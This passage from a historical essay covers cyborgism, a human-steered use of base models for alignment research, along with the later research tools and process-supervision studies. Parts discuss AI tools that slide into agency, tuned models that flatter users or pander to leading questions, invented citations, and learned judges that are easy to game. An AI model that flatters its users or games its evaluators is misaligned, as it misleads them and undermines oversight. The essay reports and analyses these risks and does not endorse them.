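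A model doesn't need goals to have this effect. Suppose that a researcher has no opinion on some assumption, and eight of every ten continuations take it for granted. If the researcher chooses among them for clarity alone, the text will adopt the assumption about four times in five. The researcher made every choice and may feel entirely in control. A direction that the model seldom takes is also hard to choose. If it appears in one sample out of a hundred, the chance of seeing it among ten samples is

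1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Someone who already has a direction in mind can steer a language model by writing a sentence that leads there. But people use the model partly to find ideas they don't have, and for those they depend on what it generates.

A base model can push a text in one direction, but this is a weaker kind of influence than an agent's because the model won't respond to failure by trying again. The narrow claim that it has no competing aims can therefore still hold, even though the objection defeats the broader claim that human preferences alone direct the thinking. One could try to measure the model's influence by giving it to people who start with opposite opinions and checking whether they finish closer together.

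A longer exchange in the comments considered what loss of control would look like. One participant listed three outcomes: the person is in control, the machine part is, or control lies somewhere in between. They thought only the first was likely to be safe enough. Another expected a failure to look less like a struggle between person and machine and more like a new set of goals that neither had at the start. This participant was still fairly optimistic, reasoning that technologies have always influenced how people think, and that a misguided cyborg without any agent-like AI can't improve itself explosively because it still has to work at a human pace.

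Even complete control would only make the system do what its operator wants. Another commenter pointed out that people with unlimited power tend to go rather crazy, and that keeping a greatly enhanced person from doing something insane would raise the alignment problem again in a harder form. This objection bears on the "neocortex prosthesis" that Kees and janus hoped to build eventually, though it seems remote from someone choosing paragraphs in Loom.

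### Usefulness and agency

Kees and janus raised the next objection themselves. Cyborgism needs models that become more useful without becoming more like agents, and this may be hard to arrange. It is sometimes possible, as when correcting and extending Wikipedia makes it more useful but no more agentic. But ChatGPT's ability to summarise a topic without further instructions makes it more useful than Wikipedia in some ways and also somewhat more agentic.

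Kees and janus's main example is a missile. An engineer can make it more accurate by improving its shape or allowing finer adjustments to the launch angle, but only up to a limit, because nobody can predict the wind and vibrations exactly. The engineer can get past that limit by installing a computer that corrects the missile's course in flight, which hands the computer a little of the goal-directed work. Each further step like this is also worth taking by itself, and the end result may be an agent that nobody set out to build. Kees and janus warned that it wouldn't help to point out that the system had involved no reinforcement learning, or that it waited for approval before acting. If it does what an agent does, its builders have probably found a new way to build one.

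The records that cyborgs produce make this more than a general worry. Each time someone uses Loom, the program can store the text so far, the continuations on offer and the one the person chose. Developers could turn that record into an automatic operator:

1. Collect many such choices.
2. Train a second model to predict which continuation the person would pick.
3. Let the second model do the picking, and run the loop without the person.

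The first two steps closely resemble how OpenAI collected preferences for RLHF. The third would save people a lot of tedious reading and let them run thousands of sessions at once. Kees and janus expected the temptation always to be there. Yet their own longer-term plan called for collecting this sort of data to make models fit their operators better, and janus wanted tools to make this easier.

Kees and janus suggested looking for tasks that need little agency. They thought that long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the last, required a lot of agency, while noticing a resemblance between two distant problems might take only an instant. They compared this to a graduate student who walks past a group of stuck undergraduates and recognises the structure of their problem. A model with very broad knowledge could be good at noticing such resemblances without being able to carry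 out a project. The distinction is helpful, but a researcher who wants to check whether a resemblance holds will soon need the long chain of reasoning.

Otherwise they relied on vigilance. They hoped to stick to directions in which the trade-off between usefulness and agency was easy to see, and to stop if the work became too dangerous. That is hard to do when each small step makes their tools better.

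### Tools that help everyone

If cyborgism worked, capabilities researchers could use it too. Kees and janus called this the weakest part of their case and their greatest worry. They had some hope that differences between the two kinds of research would limit the problem, since a tool for wordy, philosophical work might do little for people who run experiments and keep what succeeds. But they also saw that if capabilities researchers were making such fast progress with little understanding of intelligence, better thinking might help them a great deal.

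They suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that anyone could use without setup, much as the AI Safety Camp team had planned to keep its tools private. They expected these soft barriers to weaken as the methods became more useful, because a larger benefit gives outsiders a stronger reason to copy them. Stricter secrecy might hold for longer, but it also keeps a tool from alignment researchers outside the group and from critics who might show that it is useless. Secrecy therefore reduces the tool's benefit as well as its harm, and it isn't clear which it reduces more.

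Secrecy also depends on everyone who could break it. Kees and janus mentioned the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several groups can each take a harmful step alone. If eight groups independently judge whether to publish a dangerous method, and each has a 15 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.85⁸ ≈ 0.73

Most of the groups may judge correctly and the method will still probably come out.

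A later forum post, *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)*, argued for publishing. It said that people who saw an impressive cyborg tool might build more like it instead of the opaque systems that large companies were making, and that undiscovered capabilities in existing models would come to light sooner or later anyway. Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, replied that later was much better than sooner. She thought, without being sure, that public excitement about AI encouraged people to build it more than it scared them, and that widely available tools would help the builders of dangerous systems more than they would help people trying to prevent a disaster. Her biggest complaint about OpenAI was that it had turned GPT into a popular product.

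The post reports a change of mind on one point, that good tools let people experiment and experiments can lead to large advances nobody foresaw. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting. People discovered the technique by playing with GPT-3, and roughly four years later it informed the training of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. janus was one of the early discoverers, which is awkward for cyborgism, although other heavy users would surely have found the technique anyway.

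*Anti-Slop Interventions?* questions how far alignment and capabilities research conflict. It argues from the premise that disaster may be most likely to come through "slop", meaning AI work that looks good but is wrong, rather than through a scheming AI. In that case, alignment and capabilities researchers both have an interest in more accurate models, which weakens the case for keeping some dual-use work secret. But the pace of capabilities research still matters, and the two sides may not gain equally from greater accuracy.

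### Amdahl's law

Several commenters raised the speed limit that Gwern had described, using its name from computing, Amdahl's law. If a model does half of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the human half still takes 0.5 of the original time and the model's half takes 0.05, so the work as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that finished its half instantly would only double the speed. A tenfold gain is possible only if the researcher can hand over at least 90 per cent of the work. One commenter compared the human part to baking a cake, which takes about thirty minutes however many people help to mix it.

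Another commenter, who had cited Amdahl's law against the whole proposal, would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50 per cent. If the model works ten times faster than a person, a 50 per cent gain requires handing over about 37 per cent of the work, so the commenter was in effect guessing that less than this could be handed over. They pointed to the "long tail" of unusual cases, which keep a person occupied even when a machine can handle the common ones. Nobody had measured the share for alignment research, but the guess doesn't look unreasonable for conceptual work in early 2023.

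Cyborgism also adds work, because someone has to read the continuations that get thrown away. If this reading takes a fifth of the time the original job took, the total in the example rises from 0.55 to 0.75 of that time, and the speedup falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 times.

The commenter who had made the comparison with baking accepted that fully automated systems would eventually outpace people working with models. But they thought it an open question how far human-steered AI could get before then, and wanted tools that kept people involved for as long as possible. Kees and janus agreed that the gains from doing the usual work faster were limited, and hoped instead that models would make new kinds of thinking possible. Amdahl's law doesn't rule out that hope, since it compares two ways of doing the same job. Evidence for new kinds of thinking would have to be an idea or result that people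 had failed to reach on their own, and in 2023 janus could offer only hints of one.

### Wentworth's criticism of the tool builders

In March 2023, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who worked mainly on theory, published the most detailed criticism of research tools. He liked the idea in principle, since even Google search, a weak cognitive tool, is plainly useful. He thought better tools might double the pace of research on the hard parts of alignment or, optimistically, multiply it by five or ten. But he doubted that the people planning to build such tools could do it.

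He compared would-be builders of alignment tools to founders of a company that makes products for laboratory biologists. He guessed that if none of the founders has done much laboratory work, their chance of making something really valuable falls to about a tenth, even if they study their users carefully, and to a hundredth or a thousandth if they don't. Most of the would-be tool builders had almost no experience of problems such as how to detect deception by a capable AI. He also suspected that many had turned to building tools to avoid working on those problems.

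Wentworth expected such people to solve the wrong problems, and gave examples from his own work. A model that produces random ideas would be no use to him, because he already had plenty. A better programming environment would help a little, but he could code an experiment in hours or days, whereas working out which experiment was worth doing took weeks or months. If the coding takes two days and the thinking takes thirty, even instant coding speeds up the work by only about 7 per cent. An automatic theorem prover could show that his definitions didn't yield the result he wanted, but not how close he was. He most needed help finding the right definitions. Training a model to do that would require examples from someone who could recognise a good definition, which the builders he had in mind couldn't do.

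The AI Safety Camp team had asked researchers what they spent their time on and which tools they would like, but Wentworth argued that an outsider may not understand the answers. He advised people to do alignment research until they had made some progress, and only then to build tools. Finding an experienced co-founder might also work, though he thought that only a few dozen people had more than a couple of years' experience with the central problems.

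He did suggest building tools to display what researchers keep track of in their heads, such as a concrete example while they work through some mathematics, or what a reader would be thinking at each point in an essay. In training researchers, he had noticed that much of their skill lay in keeping track of such things. Displaying them would free some of the researcher's memory and make the thinking easier to share. He advised starting with one person or a handful and making them much more productive, but he thought multiplying progress by five or ten would be about as hard as learning to produce top scientists reliably. He regarded some of Conjecture's work as a fairly competent attempt at this, although he thought Conjecture also underestimated the difficulty.

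Jacques Thibodeau, who had helped to run the survey and release the alignment dataset, mostly agreed. He had already taken six months away from tool building to do alignment research at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, and doubted that this was long enough. He now planned to do both, building tools for the obstacles he met in his own research so that each tool would have at least one user. This was a good response to the criticism. He was aiming for at least a tenfold speedup or, failing that, tools that led to particular breakthroughs, and was still working out when he should give up. A tenfold speedup was at the top of Wentworth's range, and by Amdahl's law it would mean handing nine-tenths of the work to a model.

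Others thought that Wentworth had exaggerated. One commenter put the penalty for inexperience at 30 to 80 per cent and pointed out that widely used research tools, such as search engines for papers, are often built by people outside the fields that use them. But the commenter couldn't think of any single product, whether built by insiders or outsiders, that had tripled the pace of research.

Another dispute, directly relevant to Loom, was over whether random ideas help researchers. A defender argued that people tend to keep thinking in the direction they have already taken, so a stream of loosely relevant text can help them change direction while they still do the thinking. The same defender worried that relying on the text too much might make a researcher favour ideas that merely sounded right. Someone else objected that the number of possible ideas grows exponentially with the number of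 separate choices involved, so an idea that depends on getting twenty yes-or-no choices right will come up at random about once in a million tries.

Loom offers a way around this if the operator can judge each choice as it is made. Each right answer then takes two tries on average, so all twenty take about forty. Without that judgement, the operator again needs a million tries. Wentworth said that he mainly wanted researchers who understood the problems and the constraints on a solution, which is the knowledge someone would need to prune well. His criticism therefore seems compatible with cyborgism for experts, but quite damaging to any hope that Loom could turn a newcomer into an expert.

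The LessWrong curator who chose *Cyborgism* for wider attention considered this dependence on the person an advantage. The curator argued that a plan to build an AI that solves alignment hides the hard part of the problem inside the AI, while cyborgism keeps it visible because a person still has to do it, with tools that extend their thinking roughly as a calculator does. The curator called cyborgism the "less doomed" strategy. The comparison with OpenAI's plan is persuasive, but keeping the hard part visible doesn't make it easier to do.

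### Long hours with a simulator

Some readers of *Cyborgism* had already tried something similar and described how it affected them. A user called Flipnash had used Git, a program for managing versions of code, to keep track of a model's branching texts, but eventually gave up the practice. After a while Flipnash stopped feeling any barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game. Hurtful things said by generated characters could then really hurt. The model also continued gloomy thoughts as readily as any others, and it was easy to lose sleep, particularly for someone who felt responsible for saving the world. Another reader had only good memories of AI Dungeon and felt most themselves when mixing their thoughts with an AI's.

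janus had experienced the same merging and had designed interfaces to encourage it, so this was partly a warning about a feature. janus accepted that cyborgism was psychologically fraught and thought that only healthy, resilient people should attempt it. The answer also drew on Loom. Someone who sees ten continuations at once can tell that any one of them is arbitrary, and so is less likely to take it to heart. janus contrasted this with ordinary chat, where a single character replies like a person on the other end of a messaging service, and where another user had described falling in love with one. But janus admitted to being affected by generated passages that felt true.

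Branching doesn't protect everyone either. One user who had grown attached to a chatbot character told her what she had said in parallel versions of the conversation. The character responded calmly, and the user stayed attached and came to enjoy the parallel versions as something they shared.

Flipnash had described losing sleep under the weight of the world, and janus considered this the main psychological danger. Another commenter warned that simulators could be addictive for people trying to escape from reality. In reply, janus proposed relying on people who cared more about solving alignment than about escaping, and expected the experience to keep them motivated because it was disturbing as well as fun. This safeguard is weak because the people who care most about preventing a catastrophe may also be the most likely to lose sleep over it, and *Cyborgism* doesn't describe any way to choose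 operators or to notice when one is in trouble.

The base models janus used learn from finished documents, so their training does not reward them for holding a reader's attention. A commenter noted that this protection might not extend to the custom models janus hoped to have, which would learn from an operator's own data and feedback. Training on what a person likes can reward a model for flattering them or keeping them at the screen, and the person giving the feedback may be slower than others to notice.

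## Cyborgism and the research tools after GPT-4

Until early 2023, most of the evidence for cyborgism came from janus. Over the following months, other people learned to use Loom in training programmes and tried it on their own problems. By then most researchers were getting used to ChatGPT, the kind of tuned assistant that Kees and janus had advised against relying on.

### The 2023 training programmes

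Kees (Nicholas Kees Dupuis) led a cyborgism team, one of fourteen that met online, at the 2023 AI Safety Camp. AI Safety Camp (2023) lists eleven participants and four outside collaborators for the team. The team used Loom with the base model code-davinci-002 and worked on six main projects, although Kees fell ill at the start and often had to put other commitments first.

The camp's summary praises the participants for making progress "in a wide variety of ways" but doesn't describe any of the six projects. According to a note at the end, GPT-4 wrote most of it. The summary is fluent but has very little content, which is what some respondents to the 2022 survey had feared from writing assistants.

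The summer 2023 round of MATS, the mentoring programme that Thibodeau had joined, also included cyborgism. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors across all subjects. An organiser commented that MATS generally preferred projects that often "touch reality", but that it supported more speculative agendas, including cyborgism, mainly as a hedge and for what the field might learn from exploring them.

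The forum sequence *Cyborgism* collects six posts, including the original proposal. Three of the others describe how the camp's participants worked with the models and are the best record of people other than janus trying the method.

### Advice for new operators

The first of these, *The Compleat Cybornaut* (May 2023), is an introduction for newcomers by ukc10014, Jozdien and Kees. The team wanted to test the early ideas about simulators by using the models, recording what happened and building tools for others. They also hoped to compile a library of prompts for different subjects, so that researchers wouldn't have to spend hours getting useful work out of a base model.

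Some of the advice is about settings. A temperature between 0.5 and slightly above 1 worked best, and above 1.5 the text was mostly gibberish. Participants generated five to ten continuations near the start of a tree, where variety was most useful, and only one or two a few levels further down. If a promising branch became dull, they raised the temperature or the number of continuations again.

Cost pushed them towards less frequent steering. Each request to OpenAI's service had to include the whole text so far, and the model read it again from the beginning. If the prompt has *p* tokens and the user generates *m* passages of *k* tokens one after another, the model reads

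m·p + k·m(m − 1)/2

tokens in total. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ten passages of 100 tokens require it to read 14,500 tokens, while a single passage of 1,000 tokens requires only 1,000. The user pays for this reading before counting any discarded alternatives. Choosing a direction every paragraph was central to the claim that the person stays in control, but it was also the expensive way to use the model.

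*The Compleat Cybornaut* divides subjects into "variance friendly" and "variance hostile" ones. An odd turn need not ruin a story, because the reader and the model can both treat it as the writer's intention, but a false claim is more likely to ruin a scientific paper. The three writers considered technical alignment research variance hostile, since there are probably few ways to design an aligned intelligence. They thought models could help with literature reviews and writing up results, but couldn't come up with good theories, theorems or new experiments.

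This was much less than Kees and janus had hoped for in February. They had wanted new kinds of thinking, whereas reviews and write-ups were roughly what Elicit and the AI Safety Camp tools of 2022 had offered. But the writers expected some of the limits to be temporary. They argued that if models later became able to do technical research by themselves, the point of cyborgism would be to limit what the models did and keep a person's insight at the critical steps.

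They were also less strict about base models. They suggested, for example, using a base model to generate many possible research directions or questions, then pursuing the best ones with a tuned model, which reasoned better and made up less. They admitted that they couldn't compare the two kinds fairly, because their base model was from the GPT-3 generation and their tuned model was GPT-4. Much of GPT-4's advantage may have come from its being newer and more capable.

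Finally, they warned that a language model extends what its user already knows but doesn't make up for a lack of knowledge, because someone who knows little about a subject will write worse prompts, miss invented facts and ask weaker follow-up questions. Wentworth had made much the same objection to tool builders who lacked research experience.

### A philosophical experiment

The team thought variance was less of a problem in moral philosophy than in most non-fiction, so it seemed a reasonable place to try this combination. In June, ukc10014's *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* described using the combination to write a reply to a 2018 essay by Paul Christiano. Christiano had asked whether an AI that didn't share human goals might still be a good successor to humanity. One of his ideas was to simulate the evolution of a whole civilisation, test whether it was "nice", and if so, give it control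 of the real world. ukc10014 did not present the experiment as rigorous or quantified.

It began with code-davinci-002 in Bonsai, Conjecture's version of Loom. ukc10014 generated many continuations of each prompt but followed them for only a few levels. In deeper trees, the original question dropped out of the model's limited context, and the model increasingly built on its own output, which turned into rants and repetition. janus had extended one branch to about 300 pages, but ukc10014 thought such wandering suited fiction better than an attempt to reach a consistent conclusion.

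The first prompt asked for further discussion of the essay in Christiano's voice. The replies were mostly short, clear lines of reasoning, though they sometimes sounded like a parody of him, and ukc10014 had not carefully checked whether they misrepresented his views. To get away from the essay's way of thinking, ukc10014 then wrote a scene in which a panel of thinkers discussed the "point of view of the universe". Base models respond better to a scene than to a request, because a scene gives them a document to continue. The panel included thinkers familiar in debates about the long-term future, such as Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, and others who were not, such as Donna Haraway and the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant.

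The panel produced more varied ideas, and the model suggested other people to read, including the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Peter Godfrey-Smith. It also cited a "Genersurzenko, V.", who appears not to exist, and a work by the real AI researcher Frank Rosenblatt that ukc10014 couldn't find. The ideas credited to these sources still seemed reasonable. Invented citations do less harm when someone wants ideas than when they want evidence, but they can't be used for further reading.

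ukc10014 then moved to ChatGPT with GPT-4, hoping that it would reduce the amount of reading. It gave passable summaries of two long books by Parfit, with arguments for and against one of his theories, but ukc10014 didn't know the books well enough to say how good the summaries were. This is an awkward result for a research aid, since a summary is most useful to people who haven't read the book, and they are the least able to check it.

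In another test, which resembled factored cognition, ukc10014 had ChatGPT list the questions that Christiano's essay raised, break them into subquestions, and then break those up in turn. Ten questions, each divided into ten parts and then into ten again, make 1,110, so a person has to prune the list. Many of the questions were useful to somebody new to the topic, but none was surprising after what the base model had produced. ChatGPT did better at explaining things. It gave examples of how unfamiliar ideas from decision theory might apply to the essay and a decent account of where Christiano and a commenter disagreed.

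The draft reply then went through a cycle:

1. ChatGPT summarised an article that might be relevant, for instance on whether people are living in a simulation.
2. ukc10014 chose a section of the draft that the article might improve and asked for comments on that section. Submitting the whole draft usually produced nothing interesting.
3. ukc10014 read the suggestions, looked for invented facts and decided what to use.
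4. ukc10014 reread the full draft for contradictions and digressions.

The third step took the most care. In a long conversation, ChatGPT sometimes changed its summary of an article to fit what had come before, a problem that ukc10014 called source infection. ChatGPT also readily gave support when asked leading questions. Getting it to push back was harder, though respondents to the 2022 survey had particularly wanted good criticism of their drafts.

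ukc10014 concluded that the person still had to do most of the reasoning and planning, and that it wasn't clear whether the models reduced a researcher's work, increased the confusion, or both. For philosophy, the benefits would probably exceed the costs only with more powerful models and a good deal of supporting software.

The finished essay, *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, appeared a week later. It argues that Christiano's test for niceness relies on the moral standards of present-day humans, and looks for a wider "view from nowhere" that might also apply to aliens and AIs. ukc10014 says a person did most of the thinking and calls the result "the most tentative and ignorant of passes" at the question.

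The essay is a useful survey, but it isn't always reliable. For example, it states that writers on the long-term future take it as axiomatic that the best universe contains the most sentient beings. Many of them value large populations, but they disagree about population ethics, and concern for the long-term future doesn't depend on that view. The essay crosses out some wordy passages but doesn't otherwise mark which sentences came from a model, so a reader can't tell whether ukc10014 wrote the overstatement or a model wrote it and ukc10014 left it in.

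In an appendix, GPT-4 rewrites the essay in the voice of Golem XIV, a contemptuous supercomputer from a book by Stanisław Lem. Much of the appendix restates the essay in florid language. But Golem also accuses people of hypocrisy for holding complete power over simulated beings while judging them by their willingness to cooperate. That is a fair objection to Christiano's thought experiment, and sharper than most of the main essay. Playing a hostile character did get a tuned model to push back, but one good objection in several pages is weak evidence for using it as a critic.

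Another team at the same camp, led by Eleni Angelou, studied AI tools for science in general. According to AI Safety Camp, the team found that models could help with parts of a researcher's work but couldn't yet do research autonomously. Asking GPT-4 to criticise its earlier answers, or to write several and choose the best, reduced the obvious mistakes. The team couldn't tell whether this made the model better at finding the truth or only better at avoiding errors that people would notice. It warned that a model trained only to be convincing would be unsafe to use for alignment research.

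### When a partnership stops helping

Even a successful partnership between a person and an AI may not last. *Cyborg Periods*, which Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar published in the same month as the cyborgism proposal, suggested thinking about this one field at a time. Each field begins with people doing better than machines. At some point a person with an AI does better than either alone, and later the AI does better without the person. If *H*, *A* and *T* stand for how well the human, the AI and the team perform, the cyborg period lasts as long as

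T > H and T > A

The period can begin when a more capable AI raises *T* above *H*, and it can end when further progress raises *A* to *T*.

In chess, people clearly helped computers choose moves for roughly ten years, if Gwern was right that the human contribution declined from about 2007. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a public match in which both players could consult computers. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, two amateurs with ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters.

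It is less clear when this period ended than when it began, because people still prepared openings. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and take days over a move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws, so it is hard to tell how much the human still adds.

Different research tasks have their cyborg periods at different times. A model may be able to write code for an experiment without help long before it can do anything useful with a half-formed definition. According to ukc10014, the kind of philosophy in the June experiment had barely entered its cyborg period in mid-2023. If coding enters its period first, people who mainly write code will benefit first, including most capabilities researchers. Cyborgism needed conceptual research to enter its period before coding, or at least to stay in it for a long time.

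It's also harder to notice the end of a cyborg period in research than in chess. Chess teams found out from their losses that human choices were hurting their play. A theorist who overrules a model on a question about future AI systems may not find out for years whether the model was right. The theorist might therefore stay in charge after they stop improving the results, or hand over too early because the model's arguments sound better. Kees and janus saw a reason to keep a person in charge even if performance suffered somewhat, but *Cyborg Periods* suggests that the loss in performance would grow as models improved.

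### The loss of base models

Cyborgism depended on base models, and the best ones became harder to get just as people were learning the method. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the public only a tuned version. That month it also gave a few days' notice that it would withdraw code-davinci-002 from general use. After researchers complained, it kept the model available to approved projects, so Kees's team could still use it that spring. In January 2024 OpenAI retired the original davinci, the model janus had started with.

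However, a commenter on *The Compleat Cybornaut* pointed out that OpenAI was offering the base version of GPT-4 to a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks and impact of AI. The commenter urged people to apply and to report whether they got in, whether OpenAI allowed tools like Loom, which need more computing power than ordinary use, and whether it let them share their results. Such access might be enough for a few specialists, but it was a poor basis for training many alignment researchers, since a single company could end it.

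Other companies released base models that anyone with suitable hardware could run. *The Compleat Cybornaut* expected people to fall back on open models such as BLOOM and GPT-J. Meta later released much better ones, including a base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. Someone who wanted to work as janus had in 2020 could then use a stronger model than the original GPT-3, but had to give up the convenience, and usually some of the ability, of the best fine-tuned models.

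Tuned models also improved in ways that reduced the need for a human partner. By May 2023, one version of GPT-4 could take in 32,000 tokens, about sixteen times as many as the original GPT-3. Anthropic's Claude could take in 100,000, or about 250 pages at the rate used earlier for janus's trees, enough to hold most of janus's longest branch. A model may not use all of a long context well, but developers were supplying one of the "missing pieces" that Kees and janus had wanted people to provide.

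Some users put tuned models into Loom anyway. They found that GPT-4 needed a temperature of about 1.2 or 1.3 before its continuations varied enough, and that higher settings produced nonsense. *The Compleat Cybornaut* anticipated this situation and described cyborgism as more of a "practice" or "attitude" than a method tied to one kind of model. This description made cyborgism easier to continue with tuned models but weakened the safety argument, which was about base models. A person steering a tuned assistant must rely more on their own vigilance.

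### Later tools and projects

Loom became easier to obtain. Bonsai remained Conjecture's property, but by May 2023 there was a public version in Python, along with Worldspider, which added branching to the code editor VS Code. *The Compleat Cybornaut* predicted that these would converge on one openly available successor. Publishing Loom lowered one of the soft barriers that Kees and janus had wanted to keep, though it probably did little harm, since nobody had shown that Loom sped up capabilities research.

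In July 2024 Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released Pantheon, a different kind of interface. LessWrong's tag page for *Cyborgism* includes it. The user types their thoughts one at a time, as if thinking aloud. AI characters called daemons read the growing record and add comments or questions, which the user can take up or ignore.

Pantheon reverses the division of labour in Loom. The person writes the main line of thought, and the model can influence it only by suggestion. This partly answers the objection about who is really steering. It also loses much of what made Loom distinctive, because characters that comment on a person's notes don't require a base model or much skill in handling one. Pantheon's characters are close to the simulated critics that respondents to the 2022 survey had asked for.

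By March 2026, Dupuis had co-founded Mosaic Labs with Vanhanen. They were developing Nexus, a discussion platform meant to help groups reason better, and he described his work as building tools for group dialogues with the help of AI. The original proposal described people sharing their personal models in "hiveminds". Nexus is also meant to help people think together, but its stated roots are in collective deliberation and digital democracy, and its purpose is much broader than alignment research.

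janus went further into the study of the models themselves, a line of work that later included Anima Labs, a group concerned with how models behave. *The Compleat Cybornaut* had already presented "model psychology", the attempt to learn what goes on inside a model by observing its behaviour, as a companion to interpretability. It also saw cyborgism as a complement to formal tests of what models might do once deployed. This fits janus's own account of what GPT-3 had been good for, but it makes the models the subject of the research, where the cyborgism proposal had mainly wanted them as partners in it.

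Conjecture took a different approach in 2023, which it called cognitive emulation. As ukc10014 understood the plan, Conjecture would build systems from several language models, none more capable than a person, and connect them with ordinary software that limited what each could plan or optimise. People should then be able to understand and predict the whole system. Like cyborgism, the plan avoided relying on a single powerful agent, but it apparently didn't use people to constrain the models, which makes it closer to Ought's idea of safety through understandable components. Conjecture had not explained what the other modules would be, so ukc10014 couldn't assess whether the system would be good at abstract reasoning.

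StampyAI's volunteers used the alignment dataset to build a chatbot that looks up relevant passages and answers questions about AI safety with references to them. People had asked for cited answers in the 2022 interviews, so this was one of the few requested tools that became publicly available in roughly the requested form. It serves newcomers with questions at least as well as researchers working on new problems, because the passages those researchers need may not exist yet.

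Thibodeau, who had planned to combine research with tool building, moved towards automation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists him among the people using existing models to improve and align later ones, and includes *Automating AI Safety: What we can do today*, which he wrote with Matthew Shinkle and Eyon Jang. This was a smaller reversal for him than it would have been for Kees or janus, because the 2022 tool builders had always hoped that AI would eventually generate alignment research.

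The earlier reviews in that series also give some idea of cyborgism's standing. The first, in November 2023, linked to ukc10014's June post on philosophy. The review at the end of 2024 still listed cyborgism as a live agenda, but under the heading "Make AI solve it", alongside OpenAI's work on automated alignment researchers. Kees and janus had argued against that approach in their proposal, which relied on a person to solve the problem.

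None of the camp's three posts on working with the models claims an alignment result that people had failed to reach without the models. Their most definite findings are about the models, such as how deep to let a tree grow or how a long conversation distorts a summary. The June experiment produced a finished essay, but ukc10014 didn't record how long it took or write a comparable one without the models.

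## Process supervision and Elicit after 2023

Process supervision was tested on a far larger scale than cyborgism. In May 2023, four months after Ought's experiments on medical trials, OpenAI compared feedback on each step of a solution with feedback on the final answer. It used models built from GPT-4 and about 800,000 human labels. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had helped write OpenAI's plan for automating alignment research, both worked on the comparison. Feedback on steps worked better, but by early 2025 a leading developer was training its reasoning models mainly on final answers. Meanwhile, Elicit, which Ought had built partly to demonstrate process supervision, had become a separate company.

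### Ratings for every step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems whose final answers a program can usually check. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step to a line. Human labellers marked each step as positive (correct and reasonable), negative or neutral, and training used their labels only up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelling was expensive, so the researchers chose to label solutions that their best model at the time rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer.

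A second model, the process reward model, learned to predict the labels. If pᵢ is its estimate of the probability that step *i* is correct, its score for the whole solution is

score = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

Nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.1 give a score of about 0.08, so a single doubtful step is enough to make a solution score low. An alternative, the outcome reward model, learned only from whether solutions reached the right answer.

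Each reward model then chose among as many as 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process model chose correctly 78.2 per cent of the time, more often than the outcome model or a simple majority vote among the answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of feedback differed, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Feedback on steps again produced better results.

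They also tried 234 questions from recent examinations that the models could not have seen. The process model got 72.9 per cent right, the outcome model 63.8 per cent and the majority vote 61.3 per cent. On the mathematics contest problems, which were the hardest in the set, the process model led the outcome model by only about four points. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically failed to generalise to problems harder than MATH, and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

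The OpenAI result was still more encouraging than Ought had expected. The earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found that feedback on steps made little difference to final performance on primary-school problems, whereas in OpenAI's experiment it produced more correct final answers. But OpenAI used this feedback only to train the reward model, and deliberately did not go on to train the model that wrote the solutions. The experiment therefore shows that step ratings produce a reward model that judges finished solutions well, but does not test what happens when a model is trained to score highly with it.

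OpenAI's process supervision also differed from Ought's. Elicit's developers chose the steps in advance, and each step was a separate call to a model that received only the text it needed. For answering questions from the web, Ought had imagined one network to turn the question into searches, another to pick extracts from the results and a third to condense a long answer, with separate human examples or feedback for each. In OpenAI's experiment, one model wrote the whole solution in steps it chose itself, with everything it had already written still in its context, and people judged the steps afterwards.

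Elicit's design let someone inspect the plan before running it. When steps are rated instead, nobody knows what they will be until the model has written them, and in use another neural network judges them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such a judge is as opaque and as easy to game as a learned judge of final answers. It proposes using ordinary code to check that each step returns the expected type of result. A model can't sway this kind of check with persuasive writing, but the check might confirm that a step returned a list of dates without showing that they are the right dates.

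### Training on final answers

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and published little about how it had trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open about its competitor R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, which learned from a base model by reinforcement learning without any human solutions to imitate. The training repeats four steps:

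1. The model writes 16 responses to a question, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program checks each final answer, for instance against a known number or by running code on test cases. It also rewards the model for marking clearly where the reasoning ends and the answer begins.
3. The program compares each response's reward *rᵢ* with the rest of the group and calculates its advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).
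4. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Every step is trained with its response's advantage, so training encourages a mistaken step that didn't affect a correct answer, whereas rating each step would have identified the mistake.

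During training, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work, try other approaches and, quite suddenly, use the word "wait" more often. DeepSeek had deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model. Ought, by contrast, had hoped that human procedures could show a model how to reason well.

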